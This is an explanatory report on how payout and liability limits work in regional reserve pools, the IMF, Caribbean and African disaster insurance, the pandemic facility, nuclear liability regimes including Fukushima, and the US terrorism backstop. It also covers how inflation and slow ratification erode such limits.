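The Asian governments are discussing whether to replace promises with paid-in capital. Members would transfer their contributions in advance to a separate legal entity, which MacroScan's *ASEAN Financial Safety* describes as the closest the region would have come to an Asian monetary fund. The fund could then lend without waiting for each central bank to send dollars. Members would give up direct control of part of their reserves, and they would have to decide whether the present multiples still made sense once the money at risk had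 been paid in.

Members continued to explore more flexible multiples in 2025, according to AMRO's *Regional Resilience Reinforcing ASEAN+3's Financial Safety Net* (2026). They have also added a rapid financing facility. From 2027 they will hold a survey every three years on whether the pool is ready to raise the share available without the IMF above 40 per cent.

The BRICS arrangement has changed less. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that work on it slowed noticeably during Brazil's presidency of the group in 2025. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers called for strengthening the arrangement and admitting the group's newer members on a voluntary basis (News On AIR, 2026). The new members' entry would reduce China's share of the pool unless China also raised its commitment.

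### The IMF's limits as a comparison

An IMF member's quota determines both what it contributes and how much it can borrow. Every member can normally borrow up to 200 per cent of its quota in one year and 600 per cent in total, after repayments. The same limits can apply to every member only because the largest are expected to lend. The United States has about 17 per cent of all quotas, so 600 per cent of its quota would exceed all members' quotas combined.

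These limits are also softer than the ones in the regional pools. The IMF's directors describe them in *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024) as "not ceilings but thresholds for enhanced scrutiny and safeguards". A country can borrow more if its case passes stricter tests. This allows the fund to lend very large sums to one borrower, but makes the amount harder for the country and investors to predict.

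The board confirmed the 200 and 600 per cent limits in December 2024. Members have agreed to raise quotas by half, and the limits will then be divided by 1.5 (IMF, 2024). The country in the example would have a quota of 1.5 billion SDR and a total limit of 400 per cent, which is still 6 billion SDR. The increase needs the consent of members with 85 per cent of the quotas (IMF, 2025), so it can't take effect without the United States. In May 2026 the board extended the deadline for consent to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

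In November 2025 the IMF's board decided to lower two limits on emergency loans for low-income countries to their pre-pandemic levels by 2028, according to Channel Africa (2025). A country hit by an external shock could then have emergency loans outstanding worth up to 100 per cent of its quota, down from 150, and one hit by a large natural disaster up to 133 per cent, down from 183.

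## Limits on payouts in disaster and pandemic pools

Governments join a disaster pool by buying insurance, and unlike loans from a rescue fund, its payouts do not have to be repaid. Because governments owe nothing beyond the premium, the limit that matters most to them is the one on the payout. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the Caribbean pool made the largest payment in its history, which was less than 1 per cent of what the storm cost.

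### Paying by measurement

These pools sell parametric insurance, which pays according to a measurement of the event, such as wind speed or rainfall, rather than the damage. Jamaica's catastrophe bond uses a simple version. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding sea, each with its own threshold for air pressure at a storm's centre. If a storm crosses a box with a pressure below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives money, and it receives more for stronger storms, which have lower pressure.

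CCRIF, the Caribbean and Central American pool, feeds a storm's wind and sea surge into a computer model that holds an estimate of the value of public assets in each square kilometre of the affected country. The model calculates what fraction of that value the storm would destroy and adds up the losses. This modelled loss determines the payout, whatever the real loss is.

CCRIF can pay within 14 days because nobody has to inspect buildings. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payout doesn't match the damage. After Hurricane Tomas in 2010, Barbados received about $8.6 million and Saint Lucia $3.2 million, and some people objected that Saint Lucia's payout was far too low for its losses. Rain and landslides had done most of the damage there, but the hurricane policy counted only wind and surge (CCRIF, 2015). CCRIF later introduced a separate rainfall policy. When Hurricane Gonzalo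 hit Anguilla in 2014, the modelled wind damage was too small for a payout, but the rainfall policy paid $493,465.

### Premium, starting point and limit

A government buying a CCRIF policy chooses the starting and exhaustion points, between which the payout grows with the modelled loss, and the share of the loss between them that it passes to the pool. These choices determine the limit:

coverage limit = (exhaustion point − starting point) × share passed to the pool

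Suppose the chance that a country's modelled hurricane loss exceeds *x* million dollars in a given year is 5/*x*, so that it exceeds $100 million in one year out of 20 and $500 million in one year out of 100. The country insures 25 per cent of the loss between $100 million and $500 million. Its coverage limit is therefore $100 million, and a storm with a modelled loss of $300 million would bring it $50 million. The average payout is 0.25 × 5 × ln(500/100), or about $2 million a year. If the pool charges one and a half times the average payout, the annual premium is about $3 million.

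Passing on 50 per cent would double both the limit and the premium. A country that can't spend more than $3 million on its premium has to choose between a lower starting point and a higher limit. The table keeps the premium and the exhaustion point fixed.

| Starting point, $ million | Chance of a payout each year | Share passed on | Coverage limit, $ million | Payout for a loss of 150 | Payout for a loss of 300 |
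|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 17.5% | 79 | 17 | 44 |
| 100 | 5% | 25% | 100 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 43.9% | 132 | 0 | 44 |

Arrow's argument for deductibles supports the last row, which pays most when the loss is worst. But a government with small reserves may also need help after an ordinary hurricane, and a finance minister would have trouble defending premiums for a policy that pays out once in 40 years. In 2014/15, CCRIF's members chose hurricane policies that would start paying for storms expected once in 10 to 30 years and reach their maximum payout for storms expected once in 75 to 180 years.

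The limit applies to total payouts over a whole year. If one hurricane uses it up, the country receives nothing for a second that year unless it has paid extra to have its cover restored.

CCRIF also sets a maximum coverage limit for each policy. It was $100 million for each type of disaster in 2015, $150 million in April 2025 (CCRIF 2025), and $200 million by July 2026. Few members come near it. In 2024/25 the pool had 22 Caribbean hurricane policies with combined limits of $628 million, an average of $28.5 million. In practice, most governments' coverage is therefore limited by the premium they are willing to pay.

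### Capital and reinsurance

CCRIF's starting capital came from donors, including Canada, the European Union, the UK and France, and from its members' entry fees. The limits on all its policies for 2024/25 totaled about $1.27 billion. According to figures from the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes, CCRIF kept the first $63 million of this risk and about $859 million above the top of its reinsurance, which implies that reinsurers carried roughly $345 million in between. CCRIF had $141 million in reserves in May 2026.

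CCRIF could not pay if every policy reached its limit in the same year, and unlike the shipowners' clubs, it cannot call on its members for more money. But in its annual report, CCRIF (2025) puts its probability of default below 0.1 per cent. It has continued to expand, and Wells (2026) reports in *CCRIF lifts coverage 9% to $1.57bn for current policy year* that total cover reached $1.57 billion in 2026.

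African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, has an affiliated mutual insurer that began by covering drought, using satellite measurements of rainfall. Britain and Germany provided its capital as 20-year interest-free loans of about $95 million, according to Insurance Journal. In its first year, 2014/15, the insurer took on $134 million of risk and passed $55 million of it to reinsurers (Insurance Journal, *African Risk Capacity (ARC) Payouts to Exceed $25 Million*, 2015). Drought in the Sahel brought the first claims within months. The payouts went to Mauritania, Niger and Senegal, which had paid $8 million in premiums between them (Claims Journal, *Drought Triggers ARC Insurance Payout In Africa's Sahel Region*, 2015).

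Droughts can strike many African countries at once, so high payout limits are risky for a small insurer such as ARC Ltd. In 2022 it made 14 payouts worth $60 million (ARC Ltd., 2024). Without reinsurance, those payouts would have used up almost two thirds of its founding capital. In 2025 its premiums rose by 26 per cent to $48.6 million, and it made a record profit of $13.5 million (Jain, 2026, *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m*).

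The African pool has grown more slowly than its founders hoped. Richard Wilcox, who led its creation, thought in 2015 that it could reach $1 billion of cover by 2020. By its tenth anniversary, the pool had provided a total of $1.2 billion of cover since 2014 and paid $229.8 million in claims, according to ReliefWeb.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 at Category 5, the strongest class, and killed 45 people. On 31 October CCRIF announced a payout of $70.8 million on Jamaica's hurricane policy. It sent $8 million on 3 November and promised the rest by 13 November, according to Insurance Journal. Jamaica's rainfall policy added $21.1 million, for a total of $91.9 million.

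The catastrophe bond paid its full $150 million. Nine days after landfall, the calculation agent, an outside firm that checks the storm data, confirmed that Melissa's path and pressure met the conditions (World Bank, 2025). This brought Jamaica's insurance money to $241.9 million, none of which it has to repay. Jamaica also asked to draw on a World Bank credit line arranged before the storm.

A first estimate put the physical damage from Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica at $8.8 billion. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026), the full official assessment, also counted lost production and extra spending, and put the total at $12.23 billion. That is 56.7 per cent of Jamaica's 2024 output, according to Our Today's *Total loss and damage from Melissa estimated at US$12.2 billion*. How small the payouts look depends on which of these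 costs they are meant to cover.

| Cost of Melissa | $ million | Met by the pool | Met by the pool and the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,230 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Public sector, all costs | 2,490 | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| Public sector, extra spending on response and services | 633 | 14.5% | 38% |

Jamaica's $70.8 million hurricane payout was less than half the maximum coverage CCRIF offered per policy in 2025, so that maximum did not limit the payout. Either Jamaica had bought a lower limit or the modelled loss was below the policy's exhaustion point.

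### The case for small, fast cover

CCRIF says it exists to provide cash in the first weeks, before other money arrives, and was never meant to pay for rebuilding. By that standard it did well in Jamaica. In those weeks the government had to clear roads, run shelters and restore water while its tax revenue was falling.

Cost is the stronger argument for keeping cover small. In May 2026 Jamaica bought a new bond with $200 million of cover over four years (World Bank, 2026). Investors receive 6.75 per cent a year, or $13.5 million, while the expected annual payout is 2.48 per cent, or about $5 million. At that rate, insuring the whole cost of another Melissa would take about $825 million a year, almost 4 per cent of national output, even if investors were willing to provide that much cover. Insuring only the public sector's $2.49 billion share would still take $168 million a year. A government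 may do better to borrow after a disaster for money it does not need immediately.

Jamaica combines several sources for this reason, using its budget and credit for smaller disasters, CCRIF for larger ones and the bond for the rarest. In December 2025, Moody's raised Jamaica's credit rating, citing the country's disaster planning as one reason. Most of the evidence that the system works comes from CCRIF and the World Bank, which sell parts of it, but the upgrade is also meaningful evidence because it came soon after the country's costliest hurricane.

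Critics can point out that the payouts to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa covered only 2 per cent of the cost. The private sector bore 80 per cent of the total. Housing damage came to $4.3 billion, but the insurance money went to the government, not to the owners of the roughly 85,000 damaged or destroyed houses. The government expected a deficit of 3.5 per cent of output instead of a balanced budget. Jamaica bought a third more bond cover after the hurricane, which suggests that it considered the earlier amount too low, but the new bond would still have covered only 1.6 per cent of the cost.

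### Pooling risk across the world

A pool could offer higher limits for the same money if its members' disasters were less likely to coincide. Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Increasing countries’ financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling* that existing pools are less diversified than they could be, because they recruit within one region and do not choose members to spread the risk. They searched for the combinations of countries that diversify risk most, and found that global pools were more diversified than regional ones in every case they compared.

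Diversification reduces the capital a pool needs. Suppose two regions have five countries each, and every country has a 5 per cent chance each year of a $100 million claim. Each pool must hold enough capital to pay all its claims in at least 99 years out of 100. If the claims are independent, a regional pool needs $200 million, so the two need $400 million between them. One pool of all ten countries needs only $300 million, because there will be three claims or fewer in 99.9 per cent of years.

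Merging regional pools saves more when the same disasters hit neighbouring countries. If every storm hits all five countries in a region, each of the two regional pools needs $500 million. A merged pool also needs $500 million, half their combined total, because the chance of both regions being hit in one year is only 0.25 per cent.

The saving would be smaller in practice, because reinsurers already spread risk across the world and the regional pools buy cover from them. Merging would mainly help with the risk the pools keep. Governments may also not want to share that risk. CCRIF holds its Caribbean and Central American policies in legally separate portfolios, so a bad year in one region does not use up the other's money. This protects each group of members but gives up some of the benefit Ciullo and colleagues describe.

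### The pandemic facility

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after money for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had come too slowly. The facility insured the world's poorest countries, and donors paid the premiums. Investors and insurers used bonds and swaps to provide up to $425 million of cover in two classes. Swaps are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond.

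The payout limit depended on the disease. Payouts for influenza could come only from Class A, so they could not exceed $275 million. Ebola, Lassa fever and several other diseases were covered only by Class B, which held $150 million. Coronaviruses were covered by all of Class B and a sixth of Class A ($45.84 million), so their limit was $195.84 million.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists several conditions that all had to be met before the insurance paid out for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began. There had to be 250 cases, 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than a fifth of the cases, and cases in the eligible countries had to be growing exponentially.

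COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, but the calculation agent needed two weeks of data to establish this and announced the result in mid-April. On 27 April the facility divided the full $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The countries had received all the money by the end of September.

ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reported that disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay. Waiting does more harm in a pandemic than after a hurricane, because a hurricane has done most of its damage by the time anyone can pay, while an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. Insurance that pays only after a large epidemic is proven can't fund the early work that might prevent one. The facility also had a cash fund for smaller outbreaks, which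 gave $61.4 million to fight Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, while the insurance paid nothing.

The World Bank could answer that only 0.62 per cent of the world's known cases were in the poorest countries when the insurance paid out. Donors also received $195.84 million of cover for $107.2 million in premiums. Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the facility had by then paid out more than the public money put into it. That was partly luck, because the cover expired on 15 July 2020. If the pandemic had begun six months later, the donors would have paid their premiums and the poorest countries would have received nothing from the insurance.

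Bondholders lost $132.5 million of the $320 million they had invested. The World Bank did not renew the insurance and closed the facility on 30 April 2021.

### A fund without obligations

The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, created through the United Nations climate talks, gives developing countries grants for harm from climate change. It sells no insurance and charges no premiums. All contributions are voluntary (Climate Funds Update, 2026), so governments have no required contribution to cap.

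Governments first pledged about $661 million to the loss and damage fund at the 2023 climate conference. By spring 2025 pledges had reached $768.4 million, but donors had paid in only $321 million, or 42 per cent (CVF-V20's *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*). A government that is slow to honour its pledge loses no vote and owes no interest, whereas the UN can record unpaid dues as a debt.

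The Loss and Damage Fund limits its payouts. In its start-up phase it offers $250 million in grants of $5 million to $20 million per request, with at least half reserved for small island states and the least developed countries, according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat. That is enough for 12 to 50 grants. By July 2026 countries had requested $2.8 billion, while the fund had $474 million available, including the $250 million (Palmuu 2026, in *Loss & Damage Fund*). The start-up budget could cover about 9 per cent of the amount requested.

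In April 2026, Climate Funds Update expected the first payments late that year. Even the largest grant would be slightly less than the $21.1 million Jamaica received from its rainfall policy after Hurricane Melissa.

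## Who bears losses above the limit, and what that does to care

After Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica's households, businesses and government bore the losses that insurance did not cover. When a firm causes the loss, it may have to pay the part above the limit, along with its home state or other states. How they divide that cost can affect how careful the firm is beforehand.

### Promises of public money

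Governments differ in how firmly they commit to paying for losses above an operator's limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists the rules country by country. Dutch law adds public money until compensation for a power-plant accident reaches €3.2 billion. In Canada the operator owes up to C$1 billion, and victims get public money beyond that only if Parliament votes for it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Price-Anderson Act names no source for any money Congress might approve above the American limit.

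Other states would add very little, since the agency puts the whole worldwide nuclear fund at about $161 million.

National law may determine which victims bear the remaining losses. The agency lists such laws in a separate table, *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026). The revised Vienna Convention on nuclear liability gives priority to claims for death and injury, so people who had lost property or income would bear most of any shortfall.

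*Liability for Nuclear Damage* (2021), by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, describes the state as the insurer of last resort above the limit, "as in all other aspects of industrial society". Governments often do pay. Spain itself compensated many victims of the *Prestige* spill while the oil fund was paying only a small part of each claim. But victims can't count on the state's help unless a law commits it to a sum.

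### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, and the operator owes compensation even if it was not at fault. The operator must have ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for a large reactor site. If damage exceeds that sum, parliament decides whether the state will help.

The tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Private nuclear insurance in Japan excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so TEPCO relied on an indemnity contract that operators buy from the government. According to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), the company has received ¥188.9 billion under that contract.

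By 31 July 2026 TEPCO had paid out ¥11.74 trillion, or about $78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. The indemnity covered 1.6 per cent of this. According to TEPCO's progress report of September 2026, ¥4.01 trillion was for individuals, ¥3.80 trillion for businesses and ¥3.77 trillion mainly for decontamination, and the other ¥0.16 trillion was provisional payments. TEPCO expects the total to reach ¥13.76 trillion. Shipping bans and customers' avoidance of local products account for ¥2.16 trillion of the agreed claims, more than the ¥1.34 trillion for mental distress.

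No Japanese power company could have paid such a bill. TEPCO expected to have net assets of about ¥1.5 trillion in March 2026, even after years of state support. Bankruptcy in 2011 would also have hurt the victims, because TEPCO's bondholders had a prior claim on its assets.

Parliament instead created a state body in August 2011 to advance the money. Its founding law, the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), provides for government aid and contributions from nuclear operators. The government gives the body special bonds, which the body cashes when TEPCO needs money. It passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. Because the money is a grant, TEPCO does not have to record a debt that would make it insolvent. By July 2026 these grants had reached ¥11.55 trillion, about 61 times the indemnity.

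Japanese courts have not held the state liable for the accident since a Supreme Court ruling in 2022. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports a typical ruling, in which the court awarded 103 evacuees about ¥90 million on 2 September, all of it from TEPCO. The trillions of yen the state has provided are therefore aid that it expects to recover.

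### Who repays the Japanese state

Japan's government allows for ¥15.4 trillion of support, slightly more than TEPCO's estimate of the bill. The economy ministry set out the three parts of this support in February 2024, and each is repaid from a different source.

| Cost | ¥ trillion | Planned source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | 9.2 | Yearly contributions from TEPCO and other nuclear operators |
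| Decontamination | 4.0 | Profit on the state body's TEPCO shares |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 | The state's energy budget |

The contributions should reach ¥9.2 trillion around 2040, according to the rescue plan that TEPCO and the state body published in January 2026. Part of the money comes from power companies that had no part in the accident, and since 2020 electricity users across Japan have also contributed through grid charges. In effect, Japan set up a risk pool after the loss and charged companies and users who had never agreed to share it.

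Repayment for decontamination is much less certain. To make a profit of ¥4 trillion on the shares, the state body needs TEPCO to be worth about ¥7.5 trillion, which would take yearly profits of roughly ¥450 billion. TEPCO forecasts that its profits will rise to only ¥300 billion by the year ending March 2035. The plan acknowledges that there is no known way yet to reach the target.

Taxpayers also bear the interest, because TEPCO repays only the sums advanced. When the support was expected to total ¥13.5 trillion, Japan's Board of Audit estimated this interest at ¥218.2 billion and thought repayment could take up to 34 years, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *Study*. In 2022 AP reported that repayment had fallen behind, partly because TEPCO's finances were worsening.

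Unlimited liability still gave victims a claim for their whole loss and gave the state grounds to keep charging TEPCO. Shareholders have received no dividend since the accident, and the state body holds more than half of the votes. TEPCO's lenders did better than its shareholders because they did not have to write off their loans, although the plan calls for them to keep lending.

### How a limit changes what a firm will spend on safety

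Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Such a firm ignores the part of the loss that it would never have to pay. A legal limit has the same effect. If an accident would cause damage *D*, the firm can lose at most *L*, and a precaution costing *c* a year lowers the yearly chance of an accident from *p* to *q*, the firm saves money by taking the precaution only if

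(*p* − *q*) × (the smaller of *D* and *L*) > *c*

Suppose a plant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. With full liability, the firm buys the precaution because it cuts the firm's expected yearly bill from $10 million to $5 million. With a limit of $1 billion, the precaution cuts the expected bill only from $1 million to $0.5 million, so the firm doesn't buy it, and society loses $3 million a year. The firm would buy the precaution only if the limit exceeded $4 billion.

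A limit weakens a firm's incentive to make accidents smaller even more than its incentive to make them less likely. Suppose that for the same $2 million the firm could halve the damage, from $10 billion to $5 billion, without changing the chance of an accident. That would also be worth $5 million a year to society. But a firm with a $1 billion limit would gain nothing from it, since it would owe $1 billion either way.

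The effect is weaker when an accident would also destroy the firm's own property. If the firm would lose an uninsured plant worth more than $3 billion, it has over $4 billion at stake and buys the precaution despite the limit. The effect is also weaker under a negligence rule. Shavell showed that such a rule gives a firm with few assets a stronger incentive to take care, because taking the required care frees it from liability. In the example, the precaution would then save the firm its whole expected liability, so a limit above $2 billion would be enough to make it worth buying. Nuclear treaties lack this advantage because they make operators liable without fault.

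The best measurements of how liability limits affect care come from ordinary pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution controls. This is good evidence that limits can reduce care, but it concerns routine emissions, and no comparable study exists for nuclear accidents.

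The Fukushima accident is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, and the company commissioned more research instead of building a higher wall. TEPCO's net assets were far below the possible damage, so it had the same incentives as a firm with limited liability. But its managers may have decided not to build the wall because they thought the estimate was wrong. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion. A higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it found that they could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami.

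### What the American reactor limit is worth

Economists have tried to price the subsidy that critics see in the US liability limit by estimating the expected yearly damage above it.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first such estimate in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). They used the premiums insurers charged for the losses they covered to infer how quickly the chance of an accident falls as its cost rises, then extended that relationship to losses above the limit. They estimated the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and about $22 million after Congress raised the limit to roughly $7 billion in 1988.

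Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) kept the method but corrected the calculation, which cut the later figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put the figure at about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new reactor. The office warned that, with so little data, the true value could be higher or lower. For today's 95 reactors, the three estimates would come to about $2.1 billion, $220 million and $57 million a year.

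A mistake explains the gap between the first two estimates, and changes in prices and in the limit explain part of the other differences. A more basic problem is that premiums for small losses are a poor guide to very large ones. Suppose insurers know that each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance a year of an accident costing more than $100 million, and that no accident can cost more than $500 billion. They don't know how fast the chance falls as the cost rises between those amounts, so the table shows the expected damage above a $15.5 billion limit under three assumptions.

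| If the cost considered is 100 times higher, the chance of exceeding it is | Expected damage above the limit, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 times lower | $1.17 million |
| 100 times lower | $35,000 |
| 1,000 times lower | $1,300 |

All three assumptions give the same chance of a $100 million accident, but the highest estimate is almost 900 times the lowest. If no accident could cost more than $100 billion, the first figure would fall to about $380,000.

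Fukushima shows that losses well above the American limit are possible. TEPCO's expected bill is ¥13.76 trillion, or about $92 billion. Even if an accident at three American reactors triggered three sets of deferred premiums, the owners and their insurers would provide only about $46 billion. The comparison is rough because Japan and the United States may not compensate the same losses, though according to the NRC, American cover pays for property damage and evacuees' living expenses.

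None of these estimates measures how much care operators take. A subsidy of $22 million would not mean that operators spend $22 million too little on safety, because the shortfall depends on which precautions they have left out and what those would cost.

### Bankruptcy, licensing and compulsory insurance

Defenders of limits reply that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. A firm with $1 billion of assets behaves the same way whether the law caps its liability at $1 billion or sets no cap. This reply is strong for small firms, and TEPCO's case supports it, but it fails when the limit is well below what the firm could pay. If the firm in the example had $6 billion of assets, it would buy the precaution under unlimited liability but not under a $1 billion limit.

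A government can also require the precaution as a condition of the plant's licence. Reactor safety depends heavily on such rules, and Shavell argued elsewhere that regulation has the advantage where firms could not pay for the harm. But a regulator must know which precautions are worth having, and the operator usually knows its plant better. The regulator must also be willing to insist on those precautions. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that regulators had become too close to the industry they supervised.

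The most persuasive defence of a limit is that it makes compulsory insurance possible. Insurers won't sell unlimited cover, and a right to unlimited damages is worth little against a firm with no money. Suppose the firm in the example has only $200 million. Without insurance, its victims receive $200 million, and the precaution saves it $0.1 million a year. With a $1 billion limit and compulsory insurance up to that amount, victims receive five times as much, and a well-informed insurer could cut the premium by $0.5 million if the firm took the precaution, which is still less than the precaution costs. Insurance can restore the incentive only up to the limit, so the limit has to be high.

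Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies this argument to AI developers, using nuclear power as the precedent. He recommends compulsory insurance and a cap well above what the firms could pay themselves. He expects insurers to inspect firms, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as well as adjust premiums. He also thinks that beyond some point a higher cap would make firms do less of the activity without making them more careful. That depends on whether any worthwhile precautions remain.

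Insurance can also make firms less careful, because it pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, accepts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers have reduced harm in some industries and failed to do so in others. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurers' efforts outweigh this moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover. Trout adds that firms expecting a government rescue already have less reason to be careful. This part of the case for limits rests on theory and examples, with no measurement of the overall effect on catastrophic accidents.

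### The American terrorism programme

The US government's backstop for terrorism insurance leaves insurers with part of the loss at every level up to its limit. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and many then excluded terrorism from their policies. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. The government pays part of the claims after a large attack and charges insurers nothing in advance.

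Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government pays 80 per cent of the losses above that. If an insurer has $1 billion of such premiums and $1 billion of terrorism claims, it bears the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $800 million, for a total of $360 million. The government pays the remaining $640 million and may recover some of it later through a surcharge on business policies. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. Policyholders bear losses above that, because the government owes nothing more and neither does an insurer that has borne its share.

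The programme's effect on the supply of insurance is fairly well documented. According to the insurance broker Marsh, the proportion of its large clients with terrorism cover rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to almost 60 per cent in 2005. Congress gradually shifted more of the risk to insurers, raising their first layer from 7 to 20 per cent of premiums and lowering the government's share above it from 90 to 80 per cent. Even so, coverage stayed at around 60 per cent. Apparently a backstop can revive a market and then be reduced without the market collapsing, although the market might have recovered partly on its own as fear of another attack faded.

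In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2004), Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and colleagues examined share prices as the law went through Congress. Prices mostly fell in the industries the law was supposed to help, such as construction and property. One explanation they suggested was that a formal programme made investors expect less generous aid after an attack. If so, the backstop replaced an unwritten promise of aid that might have weakened the incentive to take care even more than the backstop did.

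The programme paid no claims in its first two decades, so its record does not show how quickly a backstop pays. Critics argue that free government cover lowers premiums, which shrinks the discount a building owner can earn by hiring guards or installing barriers, but nobody has shown how much this has reduced protection.

A similar rule could preserve some of the incentive in the nuclear example. If the firm bore the first $1 billion and 20 per cent of the other $9 billion, it would bear $2.8 billion in total. The precaution would then save it $1.4 million a year instead of $0.5 million, which is still less than the $2 million it costs. For the precaution to be worthwhile to the firm, its share of the loss above $1 billion would have to be more than a third, and it would need the assets or insurance to pay that share.

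## How limits are raised and how they lose value

A liability limit has to be high to give firms a reason to take care, and inflation reduces the real value of any limit written as a fixed sum. Members can raise the limit, but the new figure may take years to come into force, and in one nuclear treaty it took almost 18.

### What inflation does to a fixed sum

Under the nuclear compensation convention of 1997, a host state must guarantee at least 300 million SDR. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, something that cost 1 SDR in 1997 costs 1.025²⁹, or 2.05 SDR, in 2026. In 1997 prices the guarantee is now worth

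300 million ÷ 1.025²⁹ = 147 million SDR

According to WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry, the minimum guarantee was still 300 million SDR in March 2026. At 2.5 per cent annual inflation, that amount loses 51 per cent of its value over 29 years, and members would have to raise the guarantee to 614 million SDR to restore its original value. Over the same period, its value would fall to 169 million SDR at 2 per cent inflation and 127 million at 3 per cent. Setting the guarantee in SDR doesn't prevent this loss, because a basket of currencies protects against a fall in one of them but not against rising prices in all of them.

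| Limit | Agreed in | Amount, million | Value in 2026 at 2.5% inflation, in prices of the year agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state's guarantee, nuclear compensation convention | 1997 | 300 SDR | 147 SDR |
| 1992 Fund, per oil spill | 2000 | 203 SDR | 107 SDR |
| Supplementary Fund, per oil spill | 2003 | 750 SDR | 425 SDR |
| Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions, all layers | 2004 | €1,500 | €871 |

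This loss of value also weakens a firm's incentive to take care. The precaution discussed earlier, which cost $2 million a year, was worth buying only if the firm's liability limit exceeded $4 billion. With a limit of $5 billion, it would save the firm $2.5 million a year and so be worth buying at first. After ten years of 2.5 per cent inflation, the precaution would cost $2.56 million a year but, if the limit had not changed, would still save only $2.5 million.

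The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability set its minimum liability limit at $5 million and tied it to gold at $35 per ounce. This kept the minimum from shrinking but made it depend on a price unrelated to nuclear damage. In June 2007, experts advising the IAEA concluded that the minimum had grown to about $93 million, rejecting the view that it was still $5 million. If it had followed American consumer prices, which rose less than sevenfold, it would have reached only about $34 million. At $4,000 an ounce, a price gold first reached in 2025, the minimum would be $571 million, more than the 300 million SDR that states chose in 1997 when they revised the convention to give victims more.

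### Ratification and the 2004 nuclear protocols

Estrella Faria (2025) points out in *Berlingieri Lecture* that most treaties can be changed only by the procedure that created them. Governments negotiate an amendment, and each state then ratifies it, which can involve several authorities and take years.

The members of the Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions signed protocols on 12 February 2004 that raised total compensation to €1.5 billion. The old total was 300 million SDR, according to the World Nuclear Association, or about €370 million at the 2020 exchange rate. The Paris protocol needed ratification by two thirds of the convention's members and took effect on 1 January 2022.

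A European Union rule caused most of the delay. The protocol changed provisions on which courts hear claims, an area where the EU has its own law, so member states needed the EU's permission to ratify. According to the European Parliament, the EU told them to deposit their ratifications simultaneously, if possible before the end of 2006. They therefore all had to wait for the slowest legislature, which was Italy's. Spain had ratified the Brussels protocol by January 2006, according to the University of Oregon, and Switzerland and Norway had completed their part by 2010. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 13 countries that deposited their Paris ratifications together on 17 December 2021. These countries made up most of the convention's 16 members, so the others could not have brought the protocol into force without them.

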